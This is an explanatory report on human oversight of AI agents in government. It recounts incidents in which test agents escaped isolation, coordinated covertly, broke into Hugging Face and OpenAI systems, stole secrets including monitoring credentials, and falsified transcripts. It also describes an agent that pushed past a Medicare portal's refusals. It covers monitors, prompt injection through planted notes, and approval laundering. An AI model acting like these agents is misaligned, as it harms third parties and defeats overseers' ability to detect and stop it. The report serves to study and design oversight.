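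OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. That is an average of more than 500 an hour, too many for anyone to read as they were posted. The investigators also found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI describes the warnings and the response in its August 2026 incident report. The table gives the main events. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

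| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to network scanning. On-call staff trace it to a test and let the test continue. |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, OpenAI's staff open a security incident. They find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet. |
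| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face has cut off network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity in its own systems. |
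| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and connect the two incidents. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Detection was slow, though. As noze reports, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were given too little priority and nobody connected them in time. About 58 hours passed between the first loss of data and the last recorded action. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

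OpenAI's staff took much longer. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. It did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, more than nine days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data and a week after the attack had ended. By then, someone had alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

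OpenAI does not seem to have ended the attack by accident either. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR's investigators could not establish, but others continued into the next day.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's security tools monitored the network and user accounts for unusual activity. OpenAI also automatically monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this mainly covered employees' use of coding agents, not tests like this one.

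Security tools issued an alert two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, responders found that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Activity that looks like hacking is normal in a test of hacking skills, which may be why the staff were not more alarmed.

The second warning, on 5 July, was harder to dismiss. Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline the same day. They also removed the shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. Responders had known about the message board for a week, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

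Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An internal team saw agents use a message board and gain forbidden internet access in late May.

Detection was fast enough here to meet the timing condition. OpenAI had about two weeks to prevent the attack after the alert of 27 June, and more than five days after the discovery of 5 July. The responders also showed they could take a server offline within hours. They failed because they misunderstood the problem. They treated it as a set of security flaws to repair, when the more important fact was that agents kept looking for ways out and were helping one another find them. The staff of Ireland's health service similarly restarted servers instead of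 looking for the intruder.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The 19 July alert concerned a separate break-in, this time into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI published times to the minute, which allows a more precise test of the condition.

The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, from a central store. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying server, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, which was 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert and almost three hours after the agents read the secrets. To prevent the agents from reading the secrets, staff would have had to understand the alert and stop the agents within 2 hours and 40 minutes.

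OpenAI does not explain how its staff spent those hours. The alert did not identify a test, and OpenAI linked it to one only later, so staff presumably had to find the source before they could stop it. OpenAI also had no reliable way to halt all tests of a given type at once and is now building one.

The secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect it, so the monitor's credentials need the same protection as the keys for deleting a database.

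### The Medicare statistics portal

The Medicare case is closer to critical government IT, though Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, was the victim and did not run the agent. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and turned to a Services Australia portal, where it opened public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government considers the impact minor.

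Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time and calendar days.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
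| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The minister's team informs the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

The breach took place on 18 June in the United States. The email came just under 83 days later, although its Australian date is 84 days after 18 June.

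Nobody was watching the agent in a way that could have stopped it. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find it. Services Australia did not notice the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

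The agent seems to have finished within about an hour, so even an excellent response might have come too late to protect the files. But a slow response can also give others time to exploit the same weakness, and the vulnerable portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI could have limited this risk simply by telling Services Australia promptly.

### When the person who knows can't act

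OpenAI knew about the weakness in the portal, but only Services Australia could take the portal offline. When two organisations are involved, the condition must therefore also include the time one takes to inform the other. In this case, that took longer than the agency's whole response. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before writing to the agency, which did not see the email for another day and a half.

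Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This was understandable, but OpenAI should have informed the agency first, because the agency could have protected the portal while OpenAI continued to investigate. He conceded this, saying the company had learned it was better to inform those affected "even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also apologised and said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately.

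Services Australia's own delays were shorter but avoidable. OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public, which the security team checks in a "daily sweep". The email arrived before 3 a.m. on a Thursday and should have turned up in that day's sweep, but staff saw it on Friday afternoon. They began validating the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, so it could have started over the weekend if someone had treated the message as urgent. Taking a statistics portal offline for two days would have inconvenienced some researchers, a minor harm compared with leaving a possible weakness open. The agency would not want to shut down a payment system because of an unverified email, though.

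The Australian government has set up a taskforce and a review of how agencies respond to AI incidents. At the time of the hearing, it was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The affair has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

A reporting duty can get news of an incident to the affected organisation sooner, but only once the developer knows about it. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. An agency that lets a supplier run its agents should therefore ask how soon the supplier would notice a problem and how soon it would report one. It should also give the supplier a contact who answers at night.

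### The first action usually gets through

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, carried out 122 test runs. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent). These counts don't include when each action happened or when someone noticed it, so they can't be used to judge whether staff could have intervened in time.

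A person overseeing the 10 runs who intervened only after an unsanctioned action could have prevented at most nine of the 19 such actions. Even if they had stopped each run immediately, its first unsanctioned action would already have happened. To prevent more, they would have had to recognise trouble from the steps leading up to an action.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

The Medicare agent's behaviour shows why the steps before an action matter. A request to a public statistics portal is harmless on its own, but it is far more suspicious when the agent has already failed to get restricted data from another site and keeps trying after the portal refuses it too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's blocks as repeatedly telling the agent "no". A monitor that counted such refusals might have paused the agent before it opened any files.

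OpenAI is extending its monitoring to whole sequences of activity. Its aim is to cover every internal use in which a model has access to tools. The process is meant to work as follows:

1. An automatic monitor examines the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the order of its actions for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around security controls.
2. If the monitor finds something concerning, the system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most serious alerts call someone at any hour.
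3. The people on call can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause it.

A person still has to order the pause. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

The third step is the most important change. In June, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to pause. This limits U, the time for understanding, which was the main problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

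If responses took the full 30 minutes that each target allows, people would order a pause about an hour after the monitor found a problem. The next table compares this with the time available in each case, including the PocketOS deletion as an extreme example.

| Case | Time available to prevent the harm | Would an hour have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from the agents' first internet access to the first loss of data | 76 hours | Yes |
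| OpenAI's own systems, from the alert to the reading of the secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | Yes, if stopping the agents took less than 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Medicare portal, from the agent's arrival to the end of the breach | About an hour at most | Probably not |
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | No |

For the slower cases, a person always on call would have been enough. For the Medicare portal, the monitoring software would have had to pause the agent before calling a person. Even that would have been too slow for PocketOS unless the software had checked the command before it ran, which would have made it an approval gate.

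### Is there evidence that it works?

OpenAI states that its current monitor would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This would have left ample time for a process designed to take an hour. But OpenAI made this assessment after the attack and acknowledges that hindsight helped it to recognise this kind of behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it doesn't independently support this claim.

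The claim also covers only detection. OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before the attack and decided to let the test continue. Replaying old records can't show whether people will pause a test at 3 a.m. because they are unsure about an alert. Drills could, if OpenAI recorded how long staff took to stop a test and how often they wrongly let one continue.

OpenAI's report gives no false alarm rate either. METR's investigators estimate that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 500 of 20,000 agents, staff would have to check 40 false alarms, which would take 20 hours at 30 minutes each.

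The records themselves may also be unreliable. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, so the two findings may concern different records. In either case, an agency should collect its logs from the servers and networks an agent uses, where the agent can't edit them, rather than rely on the agent's own transcript.

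OpenAI also tested two safeguards from its public products. One is a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run, much like Anthropic's classifier. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack run tested. The other is the standard software and instructions around the model, which reduced attempts to compromise other systems more than 100-fold. These results also come from OpenAI alone, but they suggest that an agency using the public product would see such behaviour much less often than OpenAI did in its tests, although the safeguards would not make the agency's staff any faster at noticing it.

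### Pausing an agent in a benefits agency

OpenAI can pause a test with little disruption, because nobody depends on the result that day. An agency has to consider what a paused agent leaves unfinished, such as a payment service it has shut down but not restarted. The agency should therefore decide in advance at which points the software may pause an agent automatically and who can finish the job by hand.

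Suppose an agent updates claimants' bank details overnight and the payment run starts at 6 a.m. At 2 a.m., a monitor detects that the agent has entered the same account number for several unrelated people. Four hours is enough time to prevent the payments if the monitor calls someone who can stop the run. If the alert goes to an inbox that staff open at 9 a.m., the payments will already have gone out. An agency without night staff could set the payment system to hold payments to any account the agent has just changed. Most claimants would be paid on time, and staff could check the held payments in the morning.

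## Approving a plan or its consequences instead of single steps

When monitoring software pauses an agent, someone has to decide whether the agent may continue. That person usually sees only the next action, but the danger may come from earlier steps, as in the patching job.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a paper from November 2026, distinguishes local from cumulative violations. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the proposed action alone. To recognise a cumulative violation, the reviewer has to connect the action with earlier steps or know where a file's contents came from.

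In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an external auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that the file breaks the user's restriction.

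### A case list sent to a contractor

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Take a benefits agency that pays a contractor to plan staffing at its offices. An official asks an agent to send the contractor the number of open cases in each district, and adds that no personal data may leave the agency. The agent then takes three steps:

1. It exports the list of open cases to an internal folder.
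2. It converts the export into a spreadsheet called "workload_june", because the contractor uses that format.
3. It emails the spreadsheet to the contractor.

Staff export case lists every week, changing a file's format is harmless, and the contractor is an approved recipient. But the agent never counted the cases, so the spreadsheet still has one row per claimant, with their name, address and type of benefit. The email discloses the personal data of everyone on the list. The agency can ask the contractor to delete the file but can't undo the disclosure.

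To catch this, software has to know that the spreadsheet contains the case list. The paper's monitor keeps track of each file's origins, or lineage. It records what the agent's tools actually did and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file from existing ones, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …

L is the set of sources a file may derive from, so the new file's set contains at least all the sources of its inputs. The case list therefore remains a source of the spreadsheet, even though the spreadsheet has a new name and format.

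This rule is deliberately broad, and on its own it would raise false alarms, for example about a harmless table of district totals derived from the case list. The monitor must therefore also check what the agent did with the data, such as copying or counting rows, and compare the result with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown". Without "unknown", a gap in the records could be mistaken for evidence that the action was safe.

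### Four things to ask a reviewer

The paper proposes an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient, along with the file's history. Directly above the approve and deny buttons, it states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. The reviewer can open the recorded steps that support this statement, and must decide whether the effect violates the restriction.

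An agency could also ask the reviewer to approve the command, approve the plan, or edit the action. The table applies all four requests to the case list.

| Request | What the official sees | What they could catch | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve this command | "Send workload_june to the contractor" | A wrong recipient | The claimants' names in the file |
| Approve this plan | "Export open cases, convert the file, send it" | The missing step of counting the cases | Anything the agent changes later |
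| Approve this consequence | "The attachment contains individual case records. Sending it would give them to the contractor." | The disclosure | Effects that the monitor didn't record |
| Edit this action | A form with the file, its columns and the recipient | Columns that shouldn't be there | Errors in anything the form leaves out |

Some products already combine these requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, reports that the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and, later, its finished code changes. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject an action.

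Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, offers both approval and editing. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an assistant that books employees' leave. In the approval option, called user confirmation, the agent looks up the employee's leave balance by itself but pauses before booking any leave. The application then shows the employee the proposed booking with buttons to confirm or reject it.

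With return of control, the agent prepares the booking and hands it to the application, which shows the employee an editable form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date, and the application then submits the booking itself. However, editing can invalidate an earlier check. If the agent has confirmed that three days of leave fit within a balance of five and the employee changes three to 100, the booking system has to reject the request, because the agent doesn't check it again. If the benefits official swapped the spreadsheet for another file, the monitor would also have to work out the consequences again.

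Neither option would necessarily reveal the names in the spreadsheet. Bedrock's confirmation passes the application the function's name and inputs, which here would be a file name and an address. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewers who see only the proposed action can't review it properly. It recommends also giving them the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the potential consequences. The agency's developers would have to add this information.

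The guidance also says that both options work best when the person using the application approves the action. If someone else has to approve it, the agency needs a workflow that holds the action, notifies the reviewer and normally blocks the action if nobody answers in time. For claims processing, AWS describes an agent that gathers evidence, calculates eligibility and drafts a decision, while a written policy determines which decisions wait for a person. This saves reviewers' time, but the agency has to choose those decisions well, since in Michigan the decisions that the computer made alone were wrong most often.

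### Do people make better decisions?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested its screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and decided whether to approve 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The catch rates in the table are calculated from the published approval counts.

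| Screen | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell from 66 with the first screen to 29 with the last. The details, restriction and log account for 27 of the 37 fewer harmful approvals, and the consequence statement, which organised the facts by consequence, accounts for the other ten. After statistical adjustment, the statement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of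 3.8. It may therefore have had no effect on harmful approvals, though volunteers who saw it decided about five seconds faster than those with the log.

The statement made no difference in the cases that depended on a link across several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. The subgroup is small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

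People at work may also benefit less from a full log than the volunteers did. Several practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they skip or give up on the reasoning their agents show because there is too much of it. The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make and knew that their task was to review requests. Harmful requests were also far more common than they would be in an agency or were in Anthropic's experiment, where testers caught a much smaller share of them.

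Yan's study, in which people supervised an assistant through a simulated day, also tested decisions made in advance. Before the day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions, or 39.6 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for people who approved every action individually.

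The rules themselves let through few of these actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but the study didn't test this. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will decide better merely because an approval system describes consequences. The Ledger showed what a specific action would do, whereas Yan's participants had to set rules for whole categories.

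Neither study included plan approval, so neither provides a catch rate for it. Two papers presented in 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, address related questions. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Tang and colleagues found that overseeing agents that operate graphical interfaces helps people avoid manipulative designs but narrows their attention and adds to their mental load. Zhou, Roy and colleagues modelled how often an agent should ask users to confirm its progress.

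### Blocking instead of asking

The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences. In practice, the monitor has to produce these statements, so the researchers also tested the monitor on its own. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps.

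The monitor could also block actions automatically. Two small language models were each tested in 120 runs with planted instructions. With blocking, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

Blocking thus prevented about 88 per cent of the harm, while volunteers with the best screen caught 76 per cent of harmful requests. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that software should enforce any restriction clear enough for it to check. The paper proposes asking people mainly about the "unknown" cases and telling them what evidence is missing.

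A government agency could have many such cases. When the researchers withheld part of the records, the monitor caught only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 per cent. An old case system that doesn't record who exported which rows would create the same problem. The agency would have to improve its records before relying on either the monitor or the screen.

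### When the agent departs from its plan

Plan approval requires only one decision per job and doesn't need lineage records. People also seem to think about the plans they review, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of them. But approval is only useful if the agent follows the plan.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Several used the plan as a substitute for checking what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." The sample is too small to show how common this is, but all 17 knew agents well, and less experienced users would probably not be more sceptical.

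An agent may have a good reason to depart from a plan, as the patching agent did when it found too little disk space. In other cases, the agent loses track of the plan. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. Another found that correcting the agent midway didn't work, and had to stop it and start again with new instructions.

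Software could compare each action with the approved plan and pause the agent when they differ. The deletion of the snapshots would then have gone to a person for review, because it wasn't in the plan. This wouldn't have helped with the case list, because the agent did exactly what its plan said.

A better plan would describe the result as a table with one row per district and two columns, the district and the number of cases. A simple program could check the file against this description before the email goes out. If the agency has 12 districts and the file has 9,000 rows, the program can block the email without any record of how the file was made. This works only when someone can specify the result in advance, which is harder for an investigation than for a monthly report.

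### Tying approval to the exact action

A careful approval can still fail if the system then carries out something else. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) examines this problem in Claude Code. Sometimes the software applies an approval to a later session or to another agent. In other cases, the command stays the same but has additional effects. In one test, the user had approved a command that saves changes to a project, but in 9 of 20 runs a project setting caused it to also save a file the user had not meant to include.

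Wang's remedy is a signed approval. When the person approves an action, a separate program creates a code from the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the tool's inputs, the permitted scope and an expiry time. It uses a secret key that it doesn't give to the agent. Just before execution, the program checks the action against the code and refuses the action if any of these items has changed.

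When Wang replayed 118 test runs with this check, it stopped every case in which a different agent or session had used an approval. It made almost no difference to commands with unexpected effects, because all seven items were still correct. The paper is a working draft on a single product, and Wang set up the test environments to provoke these failures, so the rates don't show how often they occur in normal use.

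For the case list, the agency would also need to sign the file's contents. If the official approves only the name "workload_june", the agent could then replace the table of totals with the full list. The system can prevent this by including in the approval a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, and sending only a file that matches. For commands that start other programs, the agency would have to restrict what those programs can read and change.

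The same care applies to standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent may repeat it. AWS recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it revocable. Riskier actions should need regular reconfirmation or be ineligible for standing approval. An agency could thus let its agent send the contractor a two-column table every month, but not give it standing approval to send files in general.

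### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it requires?

All these designs assume that the reviewer understands the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this understanding declines as people use agents, a modern version of the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators. People who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and learn from mistakes.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing such output, making careful review even harder. This concern is reasonable, but it is a hypothesis that the paper doesn't measure.

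The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues provide some evidence of the loss of understanding. One developer spent a long time trying to make a very small change, such as to a font size, because an agent had written the code. Another released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but could say only that the lines "looked legit". These accounts show that people struggle to judge work they didn't do, but finding out whether their skills declined over time would require testing the same people repeatedly. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

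Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply, among other things, that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. The authors agree that tools help, but point out that users rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. A better screen also can't fix the fatigue of a long session. The Ledger study suggests that the objection deserves more weight than the authors give it, since better information raised the catch rate from 45 to 76 per cent. But the study's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether tools preserve people's skills over several years.

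Finally, some expect oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. It also argues that training on users' preferences isn't enough, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less critical. The first reply is sufficient for an agency that has to decide this year whether an agent may change payment records.

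### Pauses, rotation and practice

The paper's remedies are plausible, but it relies on earlier research to support them and reports no experiment of its own. Deliberate pauses have the most direct evidence. During a pause, a reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption the approval depends on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in a 2021 study that such measures can reduce people's overreliance on AI advice. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that impose them, so many staff may switch the pauses off if their agency allows it. An agency should reserve the pauses for serious decisions.

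Breaks and rotation are mainly remedies for fatigue, and the vigilance experiments support them. But a rested reviewer who no longer knows how to patch a server still can't judge a patching plan. The authors therefore also suggest rotating people between doing the same task with AI and without it.

Regular practice without the agent addresses the loss of skill. An administrator might patch one server by hand each month, or a caseworker might decide some claims without seeing the agent's draft. This should help people recognise a mistake, but expertise alone doesn't make them look for one. Deliberate pauses complement practice by giving them an occasion to look.

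The authors also recommend planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate staff. Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones, so the agency would have to vary them.

An agency could also use planted errors to test whether the other remedies work. For example, it could randomly assign half its reviewers to work unassisted one day a month, then compare the two groups' catch rates and wrongful refusals after six months.

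## Where government guidance puts human approval

Several governments have published documents, some of them binding, on when a person should approve or supervise an AI system's actions. Agencies can draw on these when designing checkpoints. Under all of them, a person should be involved in the most dangerous actions, but they differ on actions of moderate risk.

The patching job described earlier includes one such action. Suppose it is Wednesday afternoon, and the agent has installed the security update on the benefits agency's payment server. The agent must now restart the server for the update to take effect. A restart normally interrupts the service for ten minutes, but if the server fails to start again, staff have only until Friday's payment run to repair it.

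### Which documents bind

Among the main documents, only memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, clearly binds agencies already. Issued on 3 April 2025, it gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and requires them to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. It does not cover national security systems or state agencies such as Michigan's. It also creates no rights for the public, so it doesn't give a claimant a right to human review.

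M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum and appears to still be in force. The Office of Personnel Management based new advice on it in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. A revised Department of Homeland Security directive also refers to it, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, but its duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

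Two of the other documents are advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, is joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Government of Canada's 2026 *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is for federal departments, which have to check separately whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies.

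It is less clear whether Australian departments have to follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published on 4 June 2026. The agency calls the addendum "best practice guidance" and expects departments to apply it, but introduces many of its criteria with "Agencies must".

### Should the agent work on this server at all?

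The six cyber agencies are the most cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The payment server holds claimants' bank details, and its failure would interrupt an essential service, so the advice, taken literally, rules out the patching agent regardless of how the restart is handled.

However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also discuss an agent that installs security patches, and they don't rule out using agents for this work. In their example, an organisation has given the agent write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The attack works because the agent has permission to delete the logs and takes orders from someone outside the IT team. An agent that could only install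 one approved update would be much safer, so an agency could argue that the agent's work is low-risk.

The guidance also recommends controls to stop an agent from moving on its own from a low-risk task to a riskier one. This explains why it discusses approval for high-impact actions even though agents are supposed to do only low-risk work. An agency that followed the guidance would probably start with test servers and give the agent more access as staff learned its limits.

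The Government of Canada thinks agents are often best suited to narrowly defined internal work in which public servants authorise "consequential actions", though it does not restrict agents to low-risk tasks. Where possible, an agent should only be able to read and draft, and should receive permission to act only for the step that requires it. The patching agent could read the ticket and write its plan with no permission to change anything, then later receive permission to restart one specific server.

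The Office of Management and Budget is much more enthusiastic about AI. It requires agencies to remove barriers to AI and "lean forward" in adopting it, but also to stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

### Does a person have to approve the restart?

The cyber agencies give the most direct guidance. They want a person to review or approve actions where errors would have serious consequences, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means sending data out of the network. A "reset" can mean returning a machine to its original settings, which is more drastic than a restart. But even if that is the intended meaning, restarting a payment server two days before a payment run is probably risky enough to need approval.

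Another of their examples shows a limit of such approval. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. It would never ask to restart the server, so the approver would have no request to refuse. The agency would notice only if it separately checked which servers lacked the latest updates.

Canada's rule covers more actions. Departments should include a confirmation step whenever an agent's action alters a system's state, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". The guide's examples of actions that alter a system's state are sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records. Installing the update alters the server's state, and the exception doesn't apply because the restart interrupts the payment service, which nobody can undo, and the update has converted the database to a new format.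 The exception might apply to a test server that nobody is using. Both conditions have to hold, so an action that is easy to undo still needs confirmation if it could do serious damage before someone undoes it.

To apply this rule, the agency has to know what each action will set off. The Government of Canada gives the example of an agent that is only supposed to draft replies to service requests and send the requests to the right team. In some ticketing systems, replying to a request or passing it on automatically marks it as closed. During a busy period, the agent begins closing requests that nobody has fully dealt with. In the version of the example with good safeguards, an alert warns staff and they reopen the requests. A list of risky commands would probably have included "close ticket" but not "draft reply". Restarting the payment server could have a similar side effect if it released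 jobs waiting in a queue.

Confirming every change can also take a lot of time. If an agency patches 300 servers a month and each job includes three changes, confirming all 900 changes at five minutes each takes 75 hours. Canada's guide recommends that departments plan how much oversight they will need, how to resource it and how to address reviewers' fatigue, and it appears to be the only one of these documents to do so. In the US, an Agriculture Department official has already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. The guide doesn't specify one confirmation per command, so an agency could reduce the work by having an administrator confirm several similar servers together.

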